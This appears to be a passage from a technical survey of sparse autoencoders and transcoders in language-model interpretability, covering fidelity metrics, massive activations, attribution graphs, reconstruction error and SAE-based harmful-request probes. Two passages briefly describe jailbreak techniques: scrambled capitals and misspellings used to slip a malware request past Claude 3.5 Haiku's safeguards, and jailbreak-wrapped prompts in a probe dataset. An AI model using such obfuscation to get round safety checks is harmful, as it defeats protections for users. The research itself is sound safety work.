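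Gao and colleagues object that this baseline makes the SAE look better than it is. Setting the residual stream to zero removes all the information that later layers receive from earlier ones, so the loss becomes very large. If a model's loss rises from 3 nats to 13 when the activation is set to zero, an SAE that raises the loss to 3.2 scores 98%. An SAE that raises it to 4 still scores 90%, even though the model then gives the actual next token only about a third of its original probability.

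### GPT-4 with one activation replaced

In 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a different measure, the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced one. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. Splicing in the SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They report that the same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss from the zero baseline.

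Both figures can be right because loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can undo most of a large model's advantage over smaller ones. The Pythia models, an open family all trained on the same number of tokens, allow a similar calculation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of several of them. On their test text, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.967 nats, or 3.205 with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in. The unmodified Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.190. Splicing at one layer of the larger model therefore raises the loss slightly more than switching to a model with a fifth of the parameters and about a fifth of the training compute. These SAEs had only 16,384 features and trained on five million tokens, so a better SAE would raise the loss less. Still, the comparison suggests that the GPT-4 result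 is not peculiar to one model or one SAE.

The 10% figure means that the spliced GPT-4 has the same average loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. That smaller model can do far more than a tenth of what GPT-4 does, so the figure doesn't mean that the spliced model keeps only a tenth of GPT-4's abilities. The two models may also behave differently despite their equal loss. The spliced one may keep facts that the smaller one never learned and fail at things the smaller one does easily. Gao and colleagues measured the loss with a replacement at one layer, leaving every other layer intact, and used texts of only 64 tokens.

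Larger dictionaries help, though by less than one might hope. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of GPT-4 SAEs with $n$ features, of which $k$ are active per token:

$$\text{FVU} \approx e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on $n$. With 16 million features and 128 active per token, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.23, of which 0.18 would remain however many features were added. Doubling the number of active features lowers that floor by only 6%. Gao and colleagues were surprised to need the second term. They note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active feature by storing nearly every possible direction, so the floor describes the trend over the sizes they tried, not a limit in principle.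 They also found that a larger target model needs a larger SAE to reach the same FVU.

Within one family of SAEs, FVU predicts the change in output fairly well. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active features fixed and varied only the dictionary's size, the rise in cross-entropy and the KL divergence followed a smooth power law in the reconstruction error. The relation differed for SAEs with other activation functions, and it no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. FVU is far less reliable for comparing SAEs across different target models.

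### One direction that hides the error

Many language models produce *massive activations*, a few extremely large numbers at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. Early MLPs produce them, and later attention heads attend to those positions when no other token is useful. These outliers are so large that most of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, called the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounts for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B.

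This has a simple effect on FVU. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The error along PC1 and the error outside it are at right angles, so their squares add up, and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}.$$

An SAE gets most of its reward for reconstructing PC1, and it learns to do so almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

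$$\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}.$$

The approximation holds to within 0.2% in every model where it was measured. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 99.888% of the variance, so the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1 is about 890 times the reported unexplained fraction. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside PC1.

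The table gives their results for nine models. The last two columns show the rise in cross-entropy, in nats, for an ordinary SAE and for a modified one that bypasses PC1.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | FVU, total | FVU outside PC1 | Rise in loss | Rise with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
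| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The Qwen SAE's total FVU is 180 times lower than that of the Gemma-2-9B SAE, yet splicing it in raises the loss more. FVU still isn't a good predictor of the rise in loss when PC1 is left out of the calculation. Pythia-70M has the smallest error outside PC1 but the second-largest rise in loss, while Llama-3.1-8B has a large error and one of the smaller rises. Comparing SAEs on different models therefore seems to require running the later layers with each SAE spliced in.

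An SAE that reconstructs PC1 accurately in Llama-3.1-8B has captured something the model depends on, but little about the text being processed. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component of the model's activations with its overall average, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats. With the average for each token position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60. The model therefore depends on PC1 having roughly the right size at each position, and the particular text hardly matters. The result is less clear-cut for Qwen, where the overall average raises the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats and position averages bring it back only to 4.44.

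The same experiment shows how easily a baseline that badly damages the model produces a high score. Delisle and Tan's ordinary SAE would score about 98% on loss recovered if the baseline were the Qwen model with PC1 removed (one direction out of 3,584) instead of the model with the activation zeroed.

The severity of the problem varies widely among dictionaries released by other groups. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models, Delisle and Tan found a median ratio of 2.1 between the FVU outside PC1 and the total FVU. At that ratio, a dictionary with a total FVU of 10% would leave about 21% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The ratio is between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. For Qwen Scope it is 98.8, but it falls to about 1.03 when the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme values are excluded.

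Some of these differences come from preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation to the same length before encoding it, which removes most of the outliers' influence. On the original activations, the ratio for the same GPT-2 dictionary is 10.9. A published FVU therefore means little unless the reader knows which tokens it includes and how the researchers scaled the activations.

Reconstruction scores also don't show whether the features are good. SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests for SAEs, adds measures such as how well single features detect known concepts and how well people or models can describe the features. Delisle and Tan note that, in SAEBench's results, SAEs with a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity did not reliably score better on the other measures. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with random decoders did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on several such tests.

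### Features that only seem important

PC1 also distorts a common way of choosing which features to study. Researchers set one feature at a time to zero in the reconstruction, measure the rise in loss, and look first at the features with the largest effect. In Delisle and Tan's tests, most of these features did not recur in a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random start, as features that matter so much to the target model would be expected to. They counted a feature as recurring if the second SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 features with the largest effect failed to recur, averaged over pairs of runs, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

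They trace this to the many ways in which an SAE can build PC1. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, and take two features that lean to opposite sides of $v$:

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_2 = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

Adding $d_1$ and $d_2$ in equal amounts cancels $u$ and leaves a multiple of $v$. To reconstruct an activation $a v$, each needs a strength of $a / (2\cos\theta)$, which is about $2.9a$ at an angle of 80 degrees. Removing only $d_1$ then gives a squared error of about $8.3a^2$, while removing both features gives only $a^2$. Each feature looks vital when removed alone because it cancels the other's component along $u$. A second SAE can use a different $u$ or a different angle and reconstruct the activation just as well.

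Real SAEs use between 38 and 106 such features per model for this, about 1% of those in use. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Almost none recur in another run, and in the worst-affected models they rank highest in importance. As a check, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models this still caused 88% to 100% of the original damage, as expected if the damage came from upsetting the cancellation.

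Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 is weakest, don't have the problem, and about 90% of their top 50 features recur. The training objective also affects recurrence. TopK SAEs are not penalised for large feature strengths, but the older objective penalises the sum of strengths. This favours a single feature along $v$, because two features that partly cancel need much more total strength. With that penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in all eight models tested. Adding a moderate version of it to the GPT-2 TopK SAEs raised recurrence from 6% to 95% with almost no change in sparsity or error.

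Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to bypass PC1. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the later layers. In the eight models other than Gemma, the share of top features that recur rises from 4–47.5% to 73–99.5%. Fidelity improves less. In Qwen, the error outside PC1 falls by a third and the added loss by 44%. Elsewhere, the error falls by 1–5% and the added loss by 1–11%. The bypass uses one extra number per token, but removing one feature to compensate preserved at least two-thirds of the improvement in the four models tested.

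For existing SAEs, leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking makes the top 50 features about as stable as retraining does. It can also make them more useful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features. On Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 32% of the time with the corrected ranking. On Qwen, it worked only 4% of the time with the corrected ranking.

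The bypass improves the SAE partly because the SAE no longer has to reconstruct the PC1 component. The bypass copies that component from the target model on every token, so the explanation no longer accounts for it. That may be harmless for a direction that hardly depends on the text. Even with the bypass, between 11% and 28% of the variance outside PC1 remains unexplained in these nine models.

### Replacing every MLP at once

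All these results come from inserting a single reconstruction at one layer and letting the target model's own layers compute the rest. Explaining a whole computation requires replacing more of the model. Transcoders are the natural tool for this, but Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders on Gemma-2-2B raised the loss more than SAEs on the outputs of the same MLPs. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including Gemma's more complicated MLPs, training improvements that help SAEs more than transcoders, and a coding error.

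Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of a language model at once. They worked at Anthropic on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time. Their tool is the cross-layer transcoder. At each layer $\ell$ an encoder reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes feature activations:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

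Features from a layer can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one, so the prediction of an MLP's output $y^\ell$ is a sum over all layers up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, information that the model strengthens over several layers would need a new feature at each one. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it with a single feature, which makes circuits shorter and easier to read.

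The largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a larger model, a version with 30 million features and 235 active per token has an error of 21.7%, almost twice as high despite having three times as many features.

The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention sublayers. Ameisen and colleagues checked how often its most likely next token matched the target model's, and found 50% agreement for the 18-layer model. They tested only prompts on which the target model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out trivial predictions such as the second half of a common word. Agreement could well be higher on ordinary text, which includes the easy tokens.

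Half is still low for an average error of 11.5%. The transcoder was trained on the target model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer's input contains the errors of all the layers before it. The encoder therefore receives inputs unlike any in its training data, and its errors make the next layer's input even less accurate. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs. If each replacement had a 4% chance of permanently changing the final answer, independently of the others, the answer would stay the same about half the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a small chance of failure at each layer can be enough to change half the answers.

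A replacement model that disagrees with its target on half of a set of prompts can't usefully bound the target's behaviour on that set, and it predicts individual answers poorly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this disagreement and use a different construction for their studies.

### An exact match on one prompt

For a fixed prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the target model and record the error $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer and token. They then add these errors back as constants, which Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes as correcting the reconstructions so that the original MLP outputs are preserved. They also freeze, at their values from that run, the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations. The result, which they call a *local replacement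 model*, gives exactly the target model's output on that prompt.

The local replacement model is guaranteed to match the target model's output, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. A transcoder with no features would match too, because the recorded error would then be the entire output of each MLP. The errors are different for a new prompt, and researchers can only get them by running the target model again. The local replacement model can therefore break down an answer the researchers already have, but it can't predict the answer to a new prompt.

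The explanation is a diagram called an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the recorded errors and the possible outputs. The strength of each arrow is the activation of the node it starts from multiplied by a fixed weight, so each feature's input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so the explanation stops wherever a path leads back to one, and nobody can tell what the error represents.

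Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The *replacement score* is stricter: it is the share of the total influence on the output that starts from the prompt instead of an error node. For one example prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph from ordinary per-layer transcoders scores 0.78 and 0.37.

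The two completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores are far apart, probably because the paths differ in length. If every node gets a fifth of its input from errors, a path loses a fifth of its remaining explained share at each step. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives 0.40, which are close to the two replacement scores.

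Shorter paths are an improvement only if the target model uses them too. On a prompt that leads from Copenhagen to Denmark, the per-layer graph shows a chain in which Copenhagen features and Denmark features repeatedly reinforce each other, but the cross-layer graph does not. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the target model contains this chain, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines this concern in a toy network whose true circuit is known. A cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits and still match the network's behaviour, and the usual sparsity penalties favoured this. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary. If it does, some of the gain in the replacement score comes from describing a different computation rather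 than explaining more of the model's own.

People also never read the whole graph, which can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output and count whatever they cut as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Completeness fell to 0.70 at the default setting, which kept 55 nodes, and to 0.58 with 27 nodes. Researchers then merge similar features by hand and draw a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as a feature for "this is a maths problem".

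The better test is whether the graph predicts what happens when someone interferes with the target model, and a graph with many error nodes can evidently still get a good deal right. Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku seems to work out the last digit and the rough size of the sum separately and then combine them. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size stayed about right, but the last digit changed to that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for 9 should likewise have given 92, with the last digit from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Across many pairs of features, the influence that the graph assigned had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect in the target model.

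Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the target model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries didn't improve the predicted direction of the effects and made their predicted size less accurate. The recorded errors correct the original run, but they stay constant when something is changed, whereas the missing parts of the target model would respond.

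The two scores also don't measure everything that is missing. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, Haiku correctly picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to features active just after the correct option, but leaves out how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The scores don't count this omission as error. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. Later projects have still built on the method, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

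The error nodes are also unevenly spread. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware, using scrambled capitals and misspellings to get past its safeguards, and Haiku refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. This did not surprise them, because the transcoder was trained on ordinary text, which looked nothing like the prompt.

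## What is in the part that the autoencoder leaves out?

Attribution graphs leave the reconstruction error unexplained. If the error is random noise in the activation, it doesn't need explaining. But it could also contain features that the SAE hasn't learned, or information that can't be expressed as a sum of a few directions. A larger dictionary would help only with the missing features.

### Predicting the error from the activation

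*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measures how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict, which helps show where the error comes from. If an SAE has no feature for some concept, and the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, the error contains that direction whenever the concept is present. A linear map can then recover this part of the error by projecting the activation onto that direction. Errors from choosing the wrong features or strengths are harder to predict linearly, because the encoder's thresholds make them a nonlinear function of the activation.

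For each SAE, Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear prediction on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. They call the predicted part the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx + b}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The SAEs came from public collections for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the SAE, the linear prediction explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over the activation's coordinates. A separate linear prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Large and small SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens.

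Part of the linear error could simply come from shrinkage. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so the error includes a scaled-down copy of the activation itself. But the cosine similarity between the linear error and the activation is around 0.5, and it would be near 1 if shrinkage were the only cause.

The two parts respond differently to dictionary size. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 features active per token, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the fitted formula for SAEs with $M$ features as

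$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}.$$

This comes to 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million. In the smaller SAE, the linear and nonlinear errors are about equal, at roughly 16 percentage points each. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part stays nearly constant as the dictionary grows. If it does, the linear part shrinks to about 6 points at a million features, and 3 points would remain however large the dictionary became. The 3-point figure extrapolates beyond the sizes anyone has measured. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also shrinks a little.

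To interpret this, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of features $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. The error then has three sources:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \text{ missing}} w_i y_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \text{ learned}} (w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

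The introduced error comes from features that the SAE has learned but reproduces inaccurately. As the dictionary grows, only the linear error shrinks, and only unlearned features should become rarer. This suggests that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The one trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. Features from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on a test of how well a language model could describe them. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small for two kinds of error that supposedly have different origins.

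Engels and colleagues also tested the method on reconstructions instead of real activations, because the features of reconstructions are known exactly. They hid some of the features, added noise to imitate the other two sources, and tried to estimate how much noise they had added. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced error. The method failed when they used artificial activations built from random directions, so the inference relies on the unlearned features being arranged much like the learned ones.

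*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives some independent support. Its SAEs, which specialise in clinical text, leave a smaller error than Google's general-purpose ones, and less of that error is linearly predictable. We would expect this if the linearly predictable part of a general-purpose SAE's error includes medical features that the SAE had no room for.

The explanation of the nonlinear error is weaker. If the encoder caused this error by choosing poor features and strengths, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of the same features. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. The dictionary's directions might be inaccurate instead, or the nonlinear error might include more of the dense component than Engels and colleagues suppose.

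The nonlinear error affects the output, whatever its source. When Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. This doesn't settle whether the model uses the information in the error, because moving an activation in almost any direction changes the output somewhat.

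### Comparing the error with random errors

An SAE's error can be compared with a random error of the same length. In 2024 Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, replaced activations in GPT-2's residual stream with either an SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original activation. Across two million tokens, the reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. If the SAE's error were random noise, the two replacements should have had about the same effect, so SAEs seemed to be leaving out something that affected the model's output more than its size suggested.

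Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison and got the same result, but also tried a more realistic baseline. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A direction chosen uniformly at random mostly points where activations hardly vary, and the later layers respond less to such changes. So they drew two artificial activations from a distribution with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations, and used the difference between the two as the direction of the random error. They also tried the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts.

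In layer 6, the layer studied most closely, errors in these directions did about as much damage as SAE errors of the same length. In other layers, the match was generally closer than with Gurnee's baseline but varied considerably. This removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, though they still do damage. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of added and removed features, so an SAE error disturbs the model about as much as an equally large change to its ordinary content.

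*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compares SAE reconstructions with real activations by moving one activation towards another in small steps and recording the step at which the model's response rises fastest. On average this was step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE's reconstruction of one, and 52.5 for a random vector. Reconstructions evidently keep most of what makes the later layers respond to an activation as they would to a normal one, even though they lose some of its content.

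The damage done by an error of a given size depends partly on how the SAE was trained. End-to-end SAEs are trained to minimise the change in the target model's output instead of the distance between activation and reconstruction. Lee and Heimersheim note that reconstructions from end-to-end SAEs are typically far from the original activations yet change the output little. Shi and colleagues report that an ordinary SAE used 593 features, and an end-to-end SAE two, for a single direction that had no effect on the model after the first token of a text.

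A part that holds little of the variance can also affect the output more than the rest does. In a 2026 report summarised by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and other researchers split concept vectors, such as the one for a particular animal, into two parts. The first contained the directions that most affect which words the model goes on to produce, but only 6–7% of the variance. Replacing this part with the corresponding part of a second concept's vector put the second concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the other part, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in 5%. The researchers used a proprietary model, and nobody seems to have replicated the result. They also did not test whether SAEs lose the influential part.

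### Why rare features go missing

The training loss is an average over tokens, so a feature lowers it only on the tokens where the feature is present. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$, and its direction is at right angles to the rest. Without a feature for it, the squared error on those tokens is higher by $s^2$. With one, the SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature. The average gain from learning the feature is

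$$p\,(s^2 - \lambda).$$

Suppose $s = 10$ and $\lambda = 20$. A concept on one token in a hundred gives a gain of $0.01 \times 80 = 0.8$. A concept of the same strength on one token in a billion gives $0.00000008$, ten million times less. This difference matters because the dictionary has a limited number of places and other features reduce the loss more. The penalty doesn't cause the difference, because it applies only when the feature is active.

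An SAE can learn several features for a frequent concept before it learns any for a rare one. Suppose it already has the frequent feature, and adding a more specialised version would remove one more unit of squared error on each token where the concept occurs. The gain is $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$, still 125,000 times that of the rare feature.

The amount of training text matters too. Shi and colleagues cite two studies that trained each SAE for Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample that size. The 40 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4 SAE would contain it about 40 times.

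To estimate roughly how large a dictionary would be needed, suppose that the feature at rank $r$, counting from the most frequent, is active on a fraction $5/r$ of tokens, except that the first five are active on all tokens. A typical token would then have a little over 100 active features, about as many as in the SAEs described earlier. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would have rank 5 million, and one that occurs once in a billion would have rank 5 billion. An SAE that learned features strictly in order of frequency would need about 300 times as many as the GPT-4 SAE's 16 million to include the one-in-a-billion feature. The true distribution of features is unknown, so these numbers only illustrate the scale.

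Trained SAEs favour frequent features. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features of varying frequency, and found that they recovered almost none of the rare features. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the frequency of a chemical element, city, animal or food predicted whether an SAE had learned a feature for it.

Training an SAE on different text can make a concept more frequent in its training data. If a medical term is a thousand times more common in clinical notes than on the web, its feature reduces the loss a thousand times more in an SAE trained on those notes than in one trained on web text. But choosing the text requires some idea of which concepts are missing.

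### What a larger dictionary adds

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, compares SAEs feature by feature. It describes eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. The largest has 128 times as many features as the smallest and a 58% lower mean squared error, with 44 features active per token instead of 35. The last doubling of dictionary size lowered the error by only about 5%.

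To find out what the extra features were, they matched each feature of a larger SAE with the feature of a smaller SAE whose direction was most similar. If the cosine similarity was at most 0.7, they called the larger SAE's feature novel. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smallest SAE responds to words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35.

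The other 879 each closely resembled a feature in the smaller dictionary, and many were narrower versions of it. For example, the smallest SAE has a single feature for weekdays, while the one with 49,152 features has separate features for individual days. Bussmann and Leask conclude that such features mainly help the larger SAE describe the same information more sparsely.

They tested this by adding features from the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time. Adding a novel feature reduced the smaller SAE's error in 628 of 657 cases. Adding one of the other features increased the error in 598 of 879 cases, because the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added feature duplicated it. Adding all the novel features together reduced the error by almost 10%.

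More than half of the larger dictionary therefore went to concepts that the smaller one already covered in some form. If the same is true of very large dictionaries, reaching a rare concept takes even more features than estimated from frequency alone, because refinements of common concepts also take up features. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, and they obtained similar results on only one other model, Pythia-410M.

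They also combined the novel features from several SAEs into one "stitched" dictionary and retrained its decoder. A stitched dictionary with 40,214 features had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But stitched dictionaries use more features per token. One with 10,485 features had about 110 active, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. Extra active features would reduce the error even without stitching, so it isn't clear how much stitching helps.

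### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of detecting harmful user requests. A common tool for this is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. A probe can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to be more robust, because it would have to rely on the most important concepts.

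They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The harmful prompts came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. They added *jailbreaks*, text designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and wrapped harmful-looking text in innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. The training set had 4,046 examples. The 3,850 unfamiliar test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that did not appear in training.

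Smith and colleagues measured each probe by the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe on the activations reached 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Probes that used around 20 features fitted it and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

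They also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. These probes had no limit on the number of features, so this test measures more directly what the SAE leaves out. The table shows how much lower each probe scored than a probe on the original activation.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
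| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original Gemma Scope SAE, the drop is about 27 times larger on unfamiliar prompts than on new prompts of the same kind. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the activation orders fewer than one in a thousand pairs wrongly, while a probe on the reconstruction orders about one in twenty wrongly. An evaluation on only familiar kinds of prompts would have shown almost no loss.

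Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. The information may instead still be in the reconstruction, but in a form that the probe didn't learn from the training examples. Either way, someone who had only the reconstruction would have built a worse detector from the same data.

SAEs did help in preparing the experiment. An SAE feature for question marks separated the two original datasets, because only the harmless one contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar formatting differences before training the final probes. Removing them may have helped the ordinary probes more than the sparse ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with standard methods on many other datasets. The SAE probes did worse on average, and simpler methods could also find such accidental differences.

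The DeepMind team moved away from fundamental SAE research, citing these results and other groups' failures on related tasks. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour, but doubt that they will transform interpretability. They are unsure why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may lack some of the concepts, or it may represent accidental differences as clearly as the important ones.

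### Replies from researchers who still find SAEs useful

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not have made the sparse probes more robust. He thought the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. He would rather have a person read the feature labels and decide which features the classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender, and they removed the gender features without needing examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. Deleting gendered words from the text, a simpler method, later did well on the same task. Marks accepts that this is a reason to be less confident that his approach will work on harder tasks.

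A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on several failed applications as well as known faults in SAEs, including missing features. They also argued that the large gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is convincing for the probes restricted to a few features, but it doesn't apply to the probes on the full reconstruction, which show the loss most directly.

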